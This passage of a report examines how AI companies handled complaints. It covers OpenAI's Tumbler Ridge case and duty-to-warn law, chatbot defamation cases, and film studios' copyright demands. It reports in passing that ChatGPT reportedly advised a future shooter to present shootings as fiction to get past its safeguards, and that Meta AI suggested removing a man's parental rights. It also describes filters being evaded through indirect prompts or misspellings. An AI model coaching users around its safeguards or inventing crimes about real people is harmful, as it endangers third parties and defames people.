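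When OpenAI changed its criteria, it could have reviewed the accounts it had closed under the old ones. A review before February might have found this one. Global News asked exactly when the new criteria took effect but did not get an answer. In March, after a meeting with Altman, Solomon said that OpenAI would now re-examine past cases and report any that met the new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when asked.

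According to Global News (2026), Solomon had complained that the letter lacked a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, and he did not rule out legislation. CKOM reported that Altman then agreed to send him a report on the systems for identifying high-risk users, and that Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept its promises. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The RCMP could say whether it has a direct contact, and anyone in Canada could test whether ChatGPT suggests a local helpline. The other two commitments concern internal decisions, so the public would need figures from OpenAI on how many accounts it refers and how many banned users it catches.

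### British Columbia's lawsuit

The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, after seven suits by families in April and thirty more at the start of September. The province wants to recover what it spent on policing, health care, victim services and a replacement school, but has not named a sum. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

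When Sharma wrote, OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of these suits, but it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts. Altman had written to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI had nevertheless refused to share the chat history with the government.

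Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley settled part of that dispute on 3 December, when she ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for passages with advice about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited provincial privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy. If the release includes the conversations of June 2025, readers will be able to judge how far they fell short of "credible and imminent planning".

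### The argument for a duty to warn

American law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The main exception that British Columbia's case relies on comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to people the patient threatens. A therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

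The province has to persuade a court that OpenAI's relationship with a user is close enough to create a duty to protect others, as a therapist's relationship with a patient does under *Tarasoff*. It can point out that OpenAI stored the conversations, built software to find violent users, employed people to judge what the software found, and could cut the user off. But a therapist has professional training and gets to know a patient over weeks, while a reviewer reads the words of a stranger who may be writing a novel. Sharma notes that no court has yet applied the *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company.

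Doe's lawyers rely on a different rule, under which people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from the foreseeable conduct of a third person. They argue that OpenAI helped create the danger because ChatGPT wrote the reports and OpenAI's staff restored the man's account. This argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI resembles a therapist. Doe would still have to show that the reports and the restored account made a difference, since the man might have stalked her without ChatGPT.

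In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known is weaker in Doe's case, where the victim wrote to the company, and in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's own staff examined the account.

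The two cases also involve different kinds of warning. Doe knew who was stalking her and needed OpenAI to act on what she had told it. Her lawyers asked for the logs because she could not know what else he had discussed with ChatGPT. In Tumbler Ridge, people outside OpenAI could not have warned it about conversations they had never seen, so only the company could have given a warning.

### Privacy

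O'Leary's letter sets public safety against the privacy of the many people who use ChatGPT responsibly. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. Someone frightened by their own violent fantasies might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about them if the conversation could lead to a police visit.

The law restricts OpenAI less than the company has sometimes suggested. When OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, it relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts providers from disclosing users' messages. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act applies, it lets a provider tell the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI was therefore probably free to call the RCMP in June 2025,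 though how often it should make such calls is a harder question.

### False alarms at the scale of ChatGPT

O'Leary puts the number of ChatGPT users in the hundreds of millions. If very few of them are dangerous, most of the people flagged by even an accurate test will be innocent. OpenAI has not published its system's error rates, so the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that ChatGPT has 500 million users and that 500 of them, or one in a million, discuss a real plan for a serious attack in a year. The automated system flags 90% of these planners and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, which produces 450 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones. Human reviewers read every flagged account, then refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users to the police. The police receive 405 correct referrals and about 5,000 wrong ones, so about one in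 13 is right, and they receive no referral for the other 95 planners.

Even with those results, there is a case for telling the police. Most forces would want to hear of a one-in-13 chance of a serious attack, and the referrals would come to about 15 a day worldwide. A company of OpenAI's size could also afford the reviewing, which would occupy about 70 full-time staff at 15 minutes an account. The burden would fall mainly on the 5,000 people who would have to explain a conversation to the police, some of them in countries where the police are dangerous.

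In the same example, if reviewers used a looser threshold and referred 98% of the real planners but also 5% of the others, the police would hear about 36 more planners and 20,000 more innocent people. Only one referral in 58 would then be of a real planner, and officers might start to disregard them. OpenAI loosened its criteria in a similar way before February 2026. The change may well have been correct, since the old criteria missed a mass murderer, but without OpenAI's figures nobody outside the company can tell how many more innocent people it has reported to the police as a result.

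Reviewers are more likely to make correct referrals when they start from victims' notices. Suppose that people report 1,000 users by name and only 100 of those users are dangerous. Reviewers with the original error rates would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 and wrongly pick out nine others, so more than 90% of their referrals would be right. The improvement comes from the notices, which narrow the search from 500 million accounts to 1,000. This is a strong reason to read notices like Doe's before almost anything that the software flags.

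### Malicious reports

The last calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers can recognize a false report as easily as they can clear an innocent account. Doe's former boyfriend could have sent OpenAI the same kind of email about her. He had already produced dozens of official-looking documents portraying her as the abuser. A company that closed accounts or called the police on a sender's word would give stalkers another way to harm their victims.

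The logs are fairly good protection against false accusations, because an outsider cannot easily plant months of conversations in another person's account. Partners in abusive relationships sometimes know each other's passwords, so a reviewer would also have to look for logins from unfamiliar devices. The harm from a mistake also depends on the response. OpenAI can reverse a suspension within a day, as it did in August 2025, but it cannot take back a call to the police. Doe at first asked only for a ban, so OpenAI could have acted on her notice at little risk to the man even if she had been lying.

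### What police can use

British Columbia asserts in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible, but campus police in the *Tarasoff* case received a call and still released the man. The shooting also came eight months after the account was closed, so an officer who visited in June 2025 might have found a troubled teenager but no crime.

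The police need a name, a place and some reason to think the danger is real before they can act. A chatbot account may supply only an email address and a rough location, unless the user pays by card or mentions a school. The conversations can also be ambiguous. *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional, according to The Canadian Press. If that is accurate, ChatGPT helped make her messages look like the harmless ones that reviewers are supposed to ignore.

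Still, the police can combine a weak tip with information that OpenAI doesn't have, such as earlier visits to a house, a gun licence or a teacher's concerns. This is the best argument for the more flexible criteria. If a rule requires a target, a method and a time, the company must in effect finish the investigation before it reports anything. OpenAI has promised Canada direct contacts, which would help because an officer could ask follow-up questions and tell the company which referrals had been useful.

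### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe to OpenAI, 13 November 2025 | 1 day | 146 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| Doe's lawyers to OpenAI, 8 April 2026 | within 1 day | same day, according to OpenAI | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| OpenAI's own system, June 2025 | not applicable | within the month | blank | 3, narrow fix |
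| Canadian ministers to OpenAI, 24 February 2026 | 2 days | unknown | blank | at least 2, acknowledgement |

Doe's notice stayed at the second level for 145 days and reached the third only because her lawyers wrote to the company about the same man. The company suspended his account within about a day of their letter.

The June 2025 flag was not strictly a harm notice, since nobody outside OpenAI sent it, but it can be measured the same way. Closing the account was a narrow fix, because the user opened another. The score for the ministers' request depends on the four commitments and not on the more flexible criteria, because OpenAI had adopted those before the ministers asked.

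## People complain of false statements about them

Jane Doe asked OpenAI to act against a man who was misusing ChatGPT. Someone who finds that a chatbot has falsely described them as a criminal has no user to report, because the model itself produced the statement. This kind of error is known as a hallucination. Most of the people in these cases wanted the developer to stop the false statement and correct the facts, and the companies were much better at stopping statements than at correcting them.

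### Brian Hood's 28 days

In early 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, learned that ChatGPT described him as a criminal. According to The Wombat Post, ChatGPT's answers included claims that he had pleaded guilty to false accounting and been sentenced to 30 months in prison. Hood had worked for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank that was involved in a foreign bribery scandal. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), he was the whistleblower.

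Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice" on 21 March 2023. Australian defamation law generally requires this notice before a lawsuit and gives the publisher 28 days to offer amends. OpenAI had not replied when the threat to sue became news in early April, according to HR Career's *Mayor considers ChatGPT action*. The technology site Ars Technica later reported that the company filtered out the false statements before the 28 days ended. Hood never sued. He told The Courier that a case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, which he could not afford.

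### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would begin a sentence, stop at the name and show an error. Users soon found that the same thing happened with other names, including Brian Hood; the law professor Jonathan Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment; and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

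The replies broke off mid-sentence, which suggests that a filter checked each answer against a list of names as the model produced it and ended the reply when a listed name appeared. Ars Technica found that the names did not cut off replies for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so the model could still generate statements about Hood there.

Such a filter removes true statements along with false ones. ChatGPT stopped calling Hood a criminal, but it also could not tell anyone that he had exposed the bribery. Other people named Brian Hood could not use ChatGPT to rewrite a CV or summarise a contract that included their name, and a teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not have used it to sort the class register. Riley Goodside, a specialist in prompting, showed that the block could also be used against ChatGPT's users, because a blocked name in faint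 lettering inside an image would end a conversation.

Filtering a false claim about a person would do less damage than filtering the person's name. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) point out in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* that developers may be able to filter specific claims as well as names. A claim filter is harder to build, because it has to block "Hood went to prison" in any wording but allow "Hood reported the men who went to prison".

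### Arve Hjalmar Holmen: the answer changed before the complaint

Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had killed two of his sons and been jailed for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The Decoder reported that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the rest easier to believe.

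On 20 March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and was working to reduce hallucinations.

By then ChatGPT had stopped giving the answer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* credits a general change that made ChatGPT search the web when someone asked about a person. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* describes a retest in which ChatGPT listed some businessmen called Arve Holmen and said it was unsure whether they were the same person. This was a much better result than Hood's, because ChatGPT could still discuss Holmen and others with his name, and the change also helped people who had never complained.

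ChatGPT could still repeat the story if it answered without searching. noyb argues that the false data may still be inside the model and that only complete retraining could make its removal certain. This assumes that the model had stored the story. More likely, the model generated it while answering, from Holmen's details and the usual pattern of crime reports. In that case there was no false record to erase, and a retrained model might generate something similar.

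In a 2024 case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. By noyb's account, OpenAI added that it could not block the date without also blocking all other information about the complainant.

### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. On 5 August 2024 an X user posted a screenshot of a response from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, stating that he was at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee. Most of the known history comes from allegations in the complaint he filed against Meta in Delaware in April 2025.

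He replied within hours, tagging Mark Zuckerberg and three other Meta executives on X. The same day, his lawyer sent Meta's chief legal officer a letter with screenshots. The lawyer asked for an apology, removal of the false statements, a public explanation and compensation, and requested an answer within three days.

Meta's outside lawyer replied on the third day that an investigation was under way. The next day, Facebook support instead suggested that Starbuck contact "the party responsible for posting the content". Facebook had apparently handled a complaint about its own product under its procedure for users' posts.

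On 23 August, after several reminders, Meta's lawyer said by telephone that the company had made "enhancements" to keep Meta AI from giving inaccurate information about Starbuck. She said Meta considered the matter closed. She also said other chatbots had given similar answers, which Starbuck disputes.

In early December Meta AI was still telling a relative and a colleague of Starbuck's that he had been at the riot. By April 2025 its website would not discuss him at all and answered, "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." Starbuck avoided this block by asking who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. Meta AI named him, and its next answer repeated the claim that he had been involved in the riot. Meta AI's voice feature on Facebook and Instagram told a colleague that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and promoted Holocaust denial. When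 Starbuck asked the voice feature whether he was fit to be near children, it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights.

The block therefore covered only typed questions that used his name, and people could still get the falsehood in other ways. Starbuck argues that the refusals also harmed him, because people would wonder what he had done to get his name banned. That is plausible for someone already dealing with a rumour.

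Starbuck sued Meta on 29 April 2025 for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised on X within about a day and conceded that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Starbuck and Meta settled that August, and Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that he agreed to advise the company on bias in its AI. In a joint statement, quoted in *Meta makes conservative activist an AI bias advisor following lawsuit*, the two sides credited Meta with "tremendous strides" in accuracy. Starbuck would not say whether Meta had paid him. The statement is weak evidence that the problem had ended, because the two sides had just settled and the statement described no technical change.

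### Google, Starbuck and Senator Blackburn

Starbuck had complained to Google even earlier, on 13 December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles that did not exist. According to his complaint against Google, an employee contacted him that day to ask for details, then wrote ten weeks later that she had tried to help and had just resigned. He had evidently not reached anyone with authority over the product.

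Starbuck's lawyers sent formal notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. He alleges that Google's AI produced 22 sets of false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October. Some came from Gemini, Bard's successor, and many from Gemma, a model that Google releases mainly for developers. They included claims about the rape of a minor, a conviction for assault and a shooting in a Nashville car park. He sued on 22 October.

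A Google spokesperson said most of Starbuck's allegations concerned Bard's hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023 (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). But every statement he is suing over dates from 2025. Google has a better argument in its motion to dismiss, where it argues that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). His complaint rarely gives the full prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the answers followed a plain question.

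At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the company's Gemma model. When someone asked whether she had been accused of rape, the model's answer described a made-up allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. Blackburn first ran for the state senate in 1998. She called the answer defamation, cited Starbuck's case and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

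Within two days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded a copy still had it. There is no sign that Google changed the model's answer to the question.

### Walters v. OpenAI: suing without a notice

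To win a defamation case in the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person must usually prove at least negligence. These rules are based on the assumption that a writer or editor sees a statement before publication. Nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before its users do, so a complaint may be the only way anyone there learns of a particular falsehood.

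Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT without first telling the company about it, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). On 3 May 2023 Walters's friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. When Riehl pasted in the text, he got an accurate summary. When he pasted only a web address, ChatGPT answered that it could not open web pages, but later in the conversation it produced a summary anyway. That summary falsely stated that the foundation was accusing Walters of embezzling its money.

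Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She held that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him about mistakes, and he knew from experience that it could make things up. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if warnings are enough to defeat liability, nobody can win this sort of case. But the holding depends heavily on Riehl's circumstances, since he had the real lawsuit in front of him. It would be harder to apply to Starbuck's allegation that a mothers' group looked him up on Google's AI and read that women had accused him of assault.

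Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate. She answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that Walters had not identified a standard of care the company failed to meet. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert testimony in response. On actual malice, the think tank AEI quotes her as finding "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" the answer would probably be false.

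Walters's failure to request a correction mattered less than some summaries imply. Georgia law bars punitive damages for a plaintiff who did not ask for a correction or retraction before suing, so he could not recover them. But he would have lost even if he had asked, because he had proved no fault and admitted that the answer had not harmed him. If he had asked and ChatGPT had then repeated the claim, the request could have been evidence that OpenAI knew about it.

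Musser and colleagues had raised that possibility with the court, using Hood as their example. They imagined that OpenAI had received his notice and could have filtered the claim, but did nothing. They compared this with a 1989 Supreme Court case in which a newspaper refused to listen to tapes that might have disproved its story. The Court treated the refusal as evidence that the paper was avoiding the truth. Musser and colleagues argued that a developer shows actual malice if it ignores a credible notice and lets its chatbot repeat the falsehood.

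### The 2026 ruling against Google

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* did involve notices. Google asked Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the suit, relying on *Walters*, and she refused on 24 July 2026. She wrote that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while she had only a complaint and could not tell what warnings Google had shown to whom.

The two lawyers' letters, which both predated every statement in the suit, were important to Adams's reasoning. Google objected that Starbuck had not described their contents, and that they went to its legal department rather than to the people responsible for the AI's output. Adams replied that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and might have reached people who could have stopped those falsehoods. She was also not convinced that the legal department was outside the group responsible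 for policing the output.

At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, so the ruling does not establish that ignoring a notice is actual malice. Under this low standard, Adams also accepted, for now, some very weak evidence, including Gemini's answer that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about Starbuck. Gemini probably had no access to such a count and could have invented the figure, as it invented newspaper articles.

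Evidence will have to settle whether a notice covers only the false statements it describes or also later ones. Google could not have learned from a letter about Richard Spencer that its AI would later invent a shooting in Nashville. Starbuck can answer that he reported a system that kept inventing crimes about him, and that each new invention was another instance of the same fault. Google will prefer the narrower reading, because no developer can check in advance every false sentence a model might produce about one man. If courts adopt the wider reading, developers will have a strong reason to block the names of people who complain, since a blocked name cannot appear in a new libel.

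### Do powerful people get faster answers?

Senator Blackburn's case is the best evidence that developers act on complaints. Google withdrew a model from a public website within two days of her letter. Starbuck had reported false statements by Google's AI 22 months before that, and he alleges that nothing improved. Jane Doe, a private person, waited almost five months for OpenAI to act on her complaint.

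The timing also fits other explanations. Google was already facing Starbuck's lawsuit over Gemma when Blackburn wrote, and she had questioned one of its executives about the case at a Senate hearing days before. Gemma was also easy to withdraw from AI Studio because it was never a consumer product, whereas Google could hardly have withdrawn Gemini in a weekend, no matter who asked.

Starbuck's own case fits the claim poorly. He had a large audience and experienced lawyers, and Meta's head of public policy asked him in April 2025 to help publicise some of its policy changes. Meta still took 18 days to announce a fix, which failed, while OpenAI apparently filtered the claims about Hood, the mayor of a rural shire, within 28 days. Starbuck's lawsuit had the most visible effect on Meta, and an executive apologised about a day later. Holmen had no public position, and ChatGPT stopped repeating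 the false story about him before noyb complained.

A handful of disputes at three companies cannot show whether responses differed because of the complainant's power or because of the kind of notice, the product or the year. The disputes are also unrepresentative, because reporters and courts took them up. Someone who got a quick correction through a web form would have had no reason to call a journalist, and someone the company ignored might not have known how. The cases do suggest that publicity and a credible threat of litigation help, and powerful people can more easily attract publicity and make such a threat. Testing whether power affects the response would require the companies' records of who complained and how long each person waited.

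### The record on the common measure

| Notice | First reply | First measure | Confirmed remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood to OpenAI, 21 March 2023 | unknown | within 28 days, according to Ars Technica | blank | 3, narrow fix |
| Starbuck to Google, 13 December 2023 | same day, from an employee | unknown | blank | 2, acknowledgement |
| Starbuck to Meta, 5 August 2024 | 3 days | 18 days, according to Meta | blank | 3, narrow fix |
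| noyb for Holmen, 20 March 2025 | within days, through the press | none after the complaint | stopped before the complaint | 2, acknowledgement |
| Starbuck to Google, 31 July 2025 | receipt confirmed, date unpublished | none known | blank | 2, acknowledgement |
| Blackburn to Google, end of October 2025 | within 2 days | within 2 days | blank | 3, narrow fix |

Holmen's row has the lowest score because OpenAI had added web search before noyb complained, though the technical result was probably the best. Google's score for the 2023 notice would rise to the third level if Google showed that it fixed Bard's answers about Starbuck after his post. Meta's score would rise if an outside test confirmed the improvements described in the joint statement.

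## Film studios send copyright demands

A film studio's copyright complaint is easier to act on than Starbuck's complaint to Google about crimes its AI had invented about him. Nobody could predict what the AI would invent next, whereas Darth Vader looks much the same in every unauthorised picture and his owner is well known. Between December 2024 and February 2026, Disney wrote to Midjourney, Character.AI, Google and ByteDance, and the studios' trade association objected to OpenAI's video app, Sora. One company deleted characters within twelve days, while another had done nothing after six months. The complaints were similar and mostly came from Disney, so much of the difference in response is probably due to the companies that received them.

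### Midjourney: six months without a fix

Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image generator. On 11 December 2024 it received a letter from Disney complaining about pictures of Spider-Man, Buzz Lightyear, the Simpsons and other characters. Universal later wrote about Shrek, the Minions and several more. According to Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), filed on 11 June, the studios asked Midjourney to stop or at least to adopt measures that other AI services use, such as rejecting prompts that ask for the characters and checking each finished image before the user sees it. Midjourney already blocked prompts for nudity and violence, so it had the technical means to block prompts for the characters.

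The studios allege that Midjourney ignored their demands. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) admitted that it had not responded to either letter before the suit, but said that Universal's had arrived "just prior to" the filing. So only Disney had waited six months for a reply. The studios' account is slightly more favourable to Midjourney than its own, because they say it told Disney's lawyers on 11 December that it was reviewing the letter.

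In April 2025 Midjourney released a new version of its model, which the studios say still produced their characters. In August Midjourney admitted that it had taken no measures specific to the studios' works, and denied that it had to.

Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September 2025, and the court has combined the cases. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026. The order requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Someone from the company must swear that the copy leaves nothing out.

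Midjourney has also asked the judge to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision. The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins that motion, it will still face the claim that it infringes directly by making the pictures itself.

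### Character.AI deletes the characters

Character.AI's users had built chatbots that posed as characters from Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel films, and Disney sent the company a cease and desist letter. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) is dated 18 September, but Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published on 30 September, dates the letter to the previous week. Disney demanded that the company stop at once and confirm this in writing. It cited the tests in which Character.AI's chatbots had groomed and manipulated accounts registered to children, and argued that such conversations damaged its reputation and income.

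By 30 September, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company had removed the characters. The spokesperson added that rights holders decide how people may use their characters, and that the company wanted to help them offer official, "revenue-generating" versions.

Character.AI could act quickly because each chatbot was a stored item with a name and a page, like a video on a website. But it seems to have removed only some of the chatbots based on Disney's characters. Synnistry's *What Disney's Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI* reports that Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still on the service in early October. This is weak evidence from a small website, and Percy Jackson is a doubtful example because Rick Riordan wrote the novels and Disney makes the television series. But Hannah Montana is Disney's own character, so the removal was probably limited. Disney does not appear to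 have sued Character.AI.

### Sora 2: from opt-out towards permission

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the results. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the day before that copyright owners would have to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. Users were soon making videos of copyrighted characters. *The Spokesman-Review* describes one of SpongeBob SquarePants speaking from behind the president's desk. Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, according to *Cartoon Brew*.

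OpenAI changed course three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners "more granular control" over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for real people's likenesses. Owners would be able to exclude a character completely. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, and warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

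The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, objected on 6 October, so its statement cannot have caused the change Altman had announced the previous Friday. MPA chairman Charles Rivkin said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that OpenAI, not rights holders, remained responsible for preventing infringement on Sora. This went further than Altman had. Under a true permission rule, a character stays out of the app if its owner has said nothing. Altman suggested such a rule in his post but did not state the default.

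Within about a week of the launch, users were complaining that Sora refused prompts because the result would resemble other people's content. But the filter was easy to get around. The technology site 404 Media got footage resembling Nintendo's *Animal Crossing* by asking for a game called "crossing aminal". In late October a Japanese trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission, which filtering Sora's output could not achieve. The trade body argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand, so a chance to object afterwards was not enough.

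On 11 December, Disney instead agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement lasted until 24 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora to simplify its product range, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). A source told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January, and there is no sign that copyright complaints led OpenAI to discontinue it.

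### Google: YouTube first, Gemini later

The day before Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI, it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. Disney alleged that Google had copied its works on a massive scale to train AI models, and that Google's image and video generators were producing Disney characters for users, some of whom posted the results on YouTube. It demanded that Google stop training on its works, stop generating its characters, and build filters to prevent further copies. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told CNBC that earlier talks with Google had failed.

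Google responded through the press, saying it valued its long relationship with Disney and would keep talking to the company. It said it trained on public data from the open web and offered copyright owners controls, including Content ID, which finds copies of their material on YouTube. Within two days, YouTube had taken down dozens of AI-generated videos that Disney had identified. In January 2026, the trade publication Deadline reported that Gemini was refusing prompts to generate Disney characters, though it had generated the same characters in December.

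Disney had given the addresses of the YouTube videos, so Google only had to delete them. Changing what Gemini would draw apparently took some weeks. Neither measure met Disney's demand about training. When Disney wrote to ByteDance that February, it had not sued Google.

### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and well-known actors spread across social media within days. On 12 February, Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, called on the company to stop. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day, and Paramount also sent a letter. Disney's lawyers accused ByteDance of stocking Seedance with a pirated library of Disney characters and called this a virtual "smash-and-grab", according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's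 Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026).

By Sunday ByteDance had promised to prevent unauthorised use, judging by a Reuters headline listed by Piracy Monitor. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026) reports that the planned safeguards would cover famous characters and deepfakes of celebrities. But the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) notes that ByteDance did not explain what it would change. Netflix threatened to sue immediately, and Warner Bros. and Sony also sent letters.

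On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), the MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list in writing the specific steps it had taken. The letter went to ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, who had once held the same post at Warner Bros.

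The MPA said it was still finding infringing clips on social media. These clips are weaker evidence than a new test of Seedance would be, because users could have made them before ByteDance added any filter. The Decoder later reported a delay and suggested ByteDance might be using the time to strengthen its safeguards. Neither side appears to have published any reply from ByteDance to the MPA, so it is unclear whether ByteDance ever said what its measures were.

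### The developers' defences

Midjourney defends its training as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It says its models learned general visual patterns from billions of images and do not retrieve stored pictures, although a recognisable Buzz Lightyear is much harder to explain that way. It cites two rulings from June 2025, in which judges hearing authors' suits against Meta and Anthropic called the training of language models highly transformative. These rulings support Midjourney's defence of its training, but neither group of authors had shown that the model gave users substantial copies of their books.

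Midjourney's main defense for the pictures themselves is that users write the prompts and its terms forbid them to infringe. It also argues that it cannot know whether an image is unlawful until the copyright owner complains and explains how someone is using it, because people also draw famous characters for fan art, private experiments and satire. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes a similar argument, that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting".

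This is a reasonable objection to blocking every mention of Shrek, since a filter cannot distinguish a parody from a pirated poster. The objection is weaker for Midjourney's public gallery, where the studios say a search for "Yoda" brings up pictures of Yoda. Midjourney runs that gallery and could hide those pictures without judging what users do in private.

Midjourney also says the studios should have used its DMCA procedure and supplied the web address of each image, which would have let the users respond. A studio could supply addresses for pictures in the gallery, but not for pictures that nobody had generated yet, and it is disputed whether the DMCA's safe harbour covers generated images at all. Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy because dozens of its subscribers have studio email addresses, but those subscriptions do not obviously give anyone else permission to copy the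 studios' characters.

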